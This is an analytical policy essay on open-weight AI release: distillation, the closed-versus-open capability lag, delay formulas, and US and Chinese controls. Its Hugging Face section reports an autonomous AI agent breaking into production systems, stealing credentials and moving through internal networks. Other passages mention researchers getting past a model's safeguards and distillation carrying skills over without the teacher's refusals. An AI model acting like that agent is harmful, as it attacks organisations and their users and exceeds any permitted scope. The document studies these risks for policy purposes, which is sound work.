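None of this evidence measures how much longer the lag would be without distillation. When Epoch AI published its average lag of four months for early 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said that nobody had quantified distillation's effect on it. No one appears to have published a proper estimate since.

Ho's several-fold saving is in computing, and how much time it saves depends on how much a lack of computing holds a developer back. If that were the only constraint, a threefold saving would save about eleven months, based on the tenfold fall in the price of matching GPT-3 over two years. The real saving is far smaller, because Chinese developers also have to work out methods, collect problems and run experiments, and a teacher model's answers don't do that work for them.

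Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* comes nearest to a direct estimate of distillation's effect. He put the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He also cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that its basic training, the stage before a model learns to reason and follow instructions, was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz believes the later stages were closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation. On those figures, everything Moonshot did after basic training recovered somewhere between two and four months. Distillation accounts for only part of that, since Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and its copying of published techniques also contributed. These estimates are informed guesses about a single model.

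Two to four months is therefore a high estimate of distillation's effect on Kimi K3, and Lambert's account implies only weeks. Even the low end is a noticeable part of a four-to-six-month lag. Distillation should shorten the lag most for new skills where a closed company has just pulled ahead and sells the result, and least for skills where open developers already have good training of their own.

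Distillation may also help explain why the lag is so regular. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that being months behind need not mean being worse at research. Part of the lag could be the wait for access to a new model and then for a round of training to finish. MiniMax's switch within a day supports this, since it suggests that nearly all of a distiller's wait is training time. The lag for such a lab would begin when the closed model goes on sale, not when its developer finishes it.

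### Selling, restricting and not deploying

The most common policy, withholding the weights while selling access to everyone, is also the one that distillation undermines most. The seller keeps control of the exact model, but any competitor who can open an account can use its outputs to train another. Detection can make distillation harder. The security agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing evidence between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Lambert considers it almost impossible to stop distillation entirely while access is for sale.

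A seller's safeguards give more protection than that suggests, because a student model cannot copy answers that its teacher refuses to give. When outsiders found Kimi K3 oddly weak at hacking, one explanation was that Moonshot had learned programming from Claude, which refuses offensive security work. Mowshowitz found the idea interesting, though the commentator who proposed it thought general weakness at reasoning was more likely. In biology, however, Kimi K3's developers evidently did not need Fable 5's answers. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgement in computational biology on which Fable 5 refused most requests. Anthropic also worries that a student can learn a skill from many harmless examples without inheriting the teacher's reluctance to misuse it.

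Limiting access to chosen users mostly prevents distillation. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of Project Glasswing partners, which it can monitor much more closely than the general public, though some, such as Amazon, train their own models. But this restriction covers only one developer's model. OpenAI began selling the comparable GPT-5.5 to the public the same month, and the security agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from it by mid-2026. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. How much GPT-5.5 helped is unknown, since its safeguards would have blocked many offensive tasks, but Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not have stopped Z.ai from distilling GPT-5.5.

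Governments can apply the restriction to several companies at once, and the US government tried this in 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that it imposed temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Such limits cost the companies revenue. A milder option is for a company to offer its best model only inside its own products, not as a service that other software can call. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to stop offering that service soon.

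Rivals cannot directly distil a model that its developer has not deployed. They can still acquire some of its ability indirectly, because companies use unreleased models to write training data for the models they sell, which customers can then distil. This transfer is weaker, and it cannot begin until the model trained on that data goes on sale. During the seven months that OpenAI held GPT-4 back, no outside developer could have started collecting its answers at scale.

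## How much delay one developer's restraint adds

A developer that keeps its weights private cannot set the length of the public's wait, because rivals may publish an equal at any time. If it would otherwise publish today, its restraint lasts until the first adequate substitute becomes public by any route. The marginal delay is therefore

marginal delay = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

where T₁ is the time until the first rival publishes an equal, T₂ the time until the second does, and so on. A leak that puts the weights online counts as another entry in the list, and so does the developer's own later decision to publish. A rival that builds an equal and keeps it private doesn't count, since it never ends the wait.

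### Working out the wait

Nobody knows these times in advance, so the simplest approach treats them as random. Suppose each rival has a constant chance per month of publishing an equal, written λ. Its average wait is then 1/λ months. If the rivals are independent, their rates add up:

mean delay = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

A rival that would take 12 months on average has a rate of 1/12 per month. Three such rivals have a combined rate of 3/12, so the mean delay is 4 months. The mean delay is 6 months with two rivals and 12 with one.

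With three rivals, the delay averages four months but varies widely. The chance that nobody has published after t months is e^(−t/4), which is 37 per cent at four months and 22 per cent at six. A company that tells its partners to expect four months will therefore overestimate the delay nearly two times in three.

The same calculation shows that security matters more when the developer has fewer rivals. Suppose the weights would take five years on average to leak publicly, a rate of 1/60 per month. With three rivals, this risk cuts the mean delay only from 4 months to 3.75. With one rival, it cuts the delay from 12 months to 10.

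Constant rates are a crude model of how laboratories work. They imply that after six months of waiting, the average remaining wait is still four months, the same as on the first day, although a rival's training run might be nearly finished by then. Suppose instead that each of the three rivals is equally likely to publish at any moment between month 9 and month 15. Each still takes 12 months on average, but the first now publishes after an average of 10.5 months, compared with four under constant rates. Extra rivals shorten the wait a lot only if their publication dates are very uncertain.

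The delay also depends on whether rivals can distil the withheld model. If three rivals average 12 months when they can train on its outputs and 18 when they can't, keeping the model entirely in-house lengthens the mean delay from four months to six. Withholding the weights while still selling access would not gain those two months. The formula covers only one capability level, so it leaves out any delay to later ones, which nobody has measured.

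Rivals may also speed up or slow down together. If all three are waiting for the same chips or the same insight, they behave like one rival and the mean delay goes back up to 12 months. A shared government could also hold them all back, which is realistic because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are all subject to the Chinese government. If there is a one-in-four chance that it stops all three from publishing for the next year, the wait averages 16 months in that case and 4 months otherwise, or 7 months overall.

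### The closed leader and the open leader

When the developer of the best closed model withholds its weights, equally capable weights become public only when an open-weight model catches up, because the other closed companies will not publish theirs. The developer's restraint therefore adds a delay roughly equal to the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is about four months on Epoch AI's general index, four to seven in AISI's cyber tests, and closer to eight on unfamiliar work. In testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier about seven months behind America's. That gap is a rough upper limit on the delay American companies can achieve by themselves while Chinese laboratories keep publishing their weights.

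Restraint by the leading open-weight developer adds a much shorter delay, because the next open-weight developer is usually close behind. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On July 27, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had beaten GLM-5.2 on both hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, people who wanted that level of hacking ability would have waited 41 more days.

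The lead is somewhat longer looking backward. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the runner-up, matched one from November 2025, a gap of about three months of closed-model progress. In general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro had led the other open models for 29 days as of December 3 and was still ahead. GLM-5.3 led in cyber for more than a month, since it still had the best open-weight score on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. One to three months is a fair estimate of an open-weight leader's lead, though it could be longer after a jump like GLM-5.3's.

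A developer whose model is weaker than the best open-weight model adds almost no delay by withholding it. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, a stronger open-weight model had been public for four weeks. Keeping Ergo private would have delayed only customers who refuse to use Chinese models, and few of them are the attackers that withholding is meant to slow.

### Commey's model of who waits

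All of these estimates give a single date for everyone. Commey instead asks how long each group waits. His model includes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. It also includes scattered defenders, who mostly can't do these things, and opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get.

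Under restriction, the sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute after a random time with rate λ_S, and the defenders after a random time with rate λ_D. Commey then adds up how much of the future each group spends with the capability, giving earlier years more weight than later ones through a discount rate ρ. As a share of the most it could be, this is

λ / (λ + ρ)

The share rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers longer use of the capability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D, meaning that attackers find substitutes faster. Commey calls the result elementary, but it is useful because it shows that an argument about delay depends on these two numbers.

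For illustration, he assumes that attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders 1.43, with a discount rate of 0.35 a year. These figures are not based on data. Without publication, attackers would then have the capability for 73 per cent of the discounted future and defenders for 67 per cent. After one year, 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so publishing at the start would have helped defenders more. The result reverses if defenders substitute quickly (a rate of 1.5 a year) and attackers slowly (0.2). Publication then adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. Opportunists gain most in either case, since they have almost no other route to the capability.

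Faster substitution by attackers is therefore not enough to justify release. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that publishing does better than permanent control when attackers substitute faster than a threshold speed. But if opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss of control over the weights does enough harm, there is no such threshold, and control does better at any speed.

He also calculates how often a defender-first window works, meaning that the selected defenders are protected before attackers find a substitute and before the planned release. If deployment has rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance is

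μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

He assumes defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in just under five months on average. A four-month window then succeeds about half the time, and a two-week window like Z.ai's about 9 per cent of the time. Even an endless window succeeds only 72 per cent of the time, because some attackers finish before the defenders do. In his cautionary example, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year window succeeds in only 11 per cent of cases.

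Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model: permanent control, a defender-first window, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with hardly any safeguards. On his baseline assumptions, the defender-first window does best, with an ideal length of 1.72 years. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. No single developer could have held such a window in 2026, because equally capable open-weight models were arriving in about half a year. When he varied 13 of the assumptions over 2,048 combinations, open weights with default safeguards came out best in 44 per cent and permanent control in 18 per cent. But the share for permanent control ranged from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely he let the assumptions vary, so these figures are weak evidence of how often control is right in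 practice.

Commey states the limits of his model fully. It treats a substitute as either adequate or not, and it leaves out protections that fail and leaks from the chosen defenders. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which rules out events that give both groups a substitute at once. That assumption looks the most doubtful, because since 2025 capabilities have usually spread when a laboratory published an open-weight equal, which reaches both groups on the same day. After that, the groups differ mainly in how quickly they can put the open-weight model to use. Commey explores this by adding a delay between publication and use. On his baseline assumptions, publishing at once then beats a defender-first window only if defenders get the open-weight model working sooner than attackers do.

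He names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take, how long ordinary defenders take, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. His evidence on the last is one real case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. It uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. Fortune (2026) described it as apparently one of the first real attacks of this kind.

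Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards on leading closed models blocked. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

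The team needed an open-weight model that could analyze attack logs well enough and would not refuse to do so. GLM-5.2 had been public for about four weeks. If Z.ai had withheld it, the team could have tried DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was weaker in AISI's tests but might still have been good enough.

According to Commey, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI could use IM1, so the spread of open weights played no part in the attack, though a published model helped to clean up afterwards. Commey cautions that the episode does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the intrusion, and that nobody ran a matched comparison of the models on the logs. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to test a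 model they can run themselves before they need one. Commey suggests that providers could help defenders without publishing weights by giving vetted organisations a private copy of a model, or by letting identified responders switch off safeguards in an emergency, with every action logged.

### Whether the months are enough

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", and Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Their case has four steps:

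1. The best closed models reveal what attackers will be able to do before attackers can do it freely.
2. An open-weight equal follows only after some months.
3. In those months defenders can put protections in place that still work when the equal arrives.
4. Withholding weights for a limited time therefore prevents some harm that immediate publication would allow.

The evidence for both the early warning and the lag is good in cyber. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

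It is much less certain that defenders can finish in time. For cyber, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and planning for recovery from large attacks. She says she is not an expert in the field and that the buffer may be too short. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer even if no one published anything.

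A rough calculation shows how much the percentage of defenders who finish in time depends on the protection. It assumes that each defender finishes at a constant rate, and it ignores attackers who find their own substitutes. The table gives the percentage who finish within each of four windows: Z.ai's two-week delay, GLM-5.2's six-week lead over Kimi K3, Epoch AI's average lag, and the upper end of AISI's cyber estimate.

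| Average time to put protection in place | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37 | 75 | 98 | over 99 |
| 6 months | 7 | 21 | 49 | 69 |
| 2 years | 2 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 years | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

A browser maker that updates its users automatically belongs in the top row. A hospital group replacing old equipment is probably in the third, and mandatory screening of DNA orders is at the bottom or below it. The closed leader's four to seven months of delay are valuable to the browser maker but of little use for DNA screening. An open-weight leader's few weeks mainly help defenders who were nearly ready.

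People who doubt the value of withholding start from a different question, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call marginal risk. This is the extra misuse that open models make possible beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. The doubters' case goes roughly like this:

1. Only the marginal risk counts against publishing weights.
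2. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has shown that it is large.
3. Withholding gains a few months at most, while the protections that matter most take years.
4. Restricting models costs something in research, competition and defence, and enforcing the restrictions costs more as capabilities spread.
5. Effort should therefore go into protections that work whichever model an attacker has.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the extra risk, judges how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that past studies rarely covered all six steps.

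This finding dates from February 2024, and later evidence on cyberattacks counts against it. Anyone can use GLM-5.3's skill at building attacks, while closed models' safeguards block access to such skill, so it is now hard to deny that GLM-5.3 gives extra help to attackers without other means. In biology the finding has held up better, since no trial has yet shown that a published model helps novices in the laboratory.

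Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrate the downside of restriction with an example from the 1990s, when the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

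This history counts against government control of publication much more than against a company's own decision to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run, and that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time. But they oppose making restriction the main defence, and Toner agrees. She adds that opponents of restriction often argue that it will fail without addressing the danger that remains.

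The best answer to the complaint that the window is too short comes from Henry Papadatos of SaferAI. According to The Next Web, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang does. He was replying to Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. If Papadatos is right, releasing a capability to everyone at once favours attackers, and any head start for defenders is worth having.

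Four months is too short for a hospital that needs years to prepare, but much of its protection comes from the companies that write its software, and they can use that time to make repairs. The hospital still has to install the updates. Withholding therefore helps most when the maintainers of widely used software, including volunteers, get early access to the model and someone pays to get the repairs installed. For biology, the case for controlling materials is stronger than the case for withholding weights.

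### Several developers holding back

When several developers hold back, the gains grow with each one that joins. If three rivals would each take 12 months on average to publish a comparable model, a closed leader's head start averages four months. It grows to six months if one rival gives up publishing and to 12 if two do. If all three do, only a leak can end the head start, which would then average 60 months under the earlier assumption that a leak takes five years on average. Most of the benefit comes when the last rival joins, so an agreement that leaves out one capable laboratory achieves little. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. They propose tiers of openness tied to demonstrated safety, under common standards that do not yet exist.

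The US government's actions in 2026 have mostly concerned closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Since the weights were already private, the order could at most have slowed distillation, and while it lasted it also kept the models from defenders. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

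That month President Trump also signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House explained the testing plan to companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan left out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), companies would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though an open-weight model that made a leap in capability could face review later. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) covered reports that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models after all.

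Nobody can undo an open-weight release, but exempting these releases does little harm while the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one, because holding the American model back delays almost nothing. The exemption would start to matter if an American company were about to publish the strongest open-weight model in the world.

ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a July Axios report that US officials were also weighing procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings as alternatives to banning Chinese models. These measures cannot delay attackers, who will ignore them, but they could slow defenders who would otherwise do what Hugging Face did. In Commey's terms, they lower λ_D and leave λ_S unchanged.

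On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. They mainly fear that U.S. companies will become dependent on these models, which they compare to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

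The chairmen also write, in the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that the assumption of a safe six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence is that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier, but five months is hardly different from six. The foreword's better evidence of danger is an actual attack. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The marginal risk still depends on whether the attacker could have done this with something else.

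The strong American open-weight models that the chairmen want would shorten the head start of American closed ones. Adding a fourth rival that takes 12 months on average cuts the mean delay from four months to three. Commey argues more generally that US support for open models may help defenders at home while speeding up substitution abroad. He adds that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

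That decision belongs to the Chinese companies and, increasingly, to Beijing. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

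The exemption protects copies that are already abroad, which no government could recall anyway. The draft could still let Beijing delay the next GLM or Kimi if it falls on the restricted list, because even the simplified process requires a licence. The ministry said it wants to prevent misuse, among other aims, but that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. China also has strong reasons to keep publishing models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that open models and Chinese manufacturing reinforce each other, because cheap models spread through factories and their use there produces data that improves later models. The House chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

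If Beijing did use such a power, it would gain more time than any single company can. On Raschka's December figures, the lag would nearly double without Chinese releases. Only one government would have to make the decision, but it would have to give up influence it has built over years, and the gain would last only if American open-weight developers also held back.
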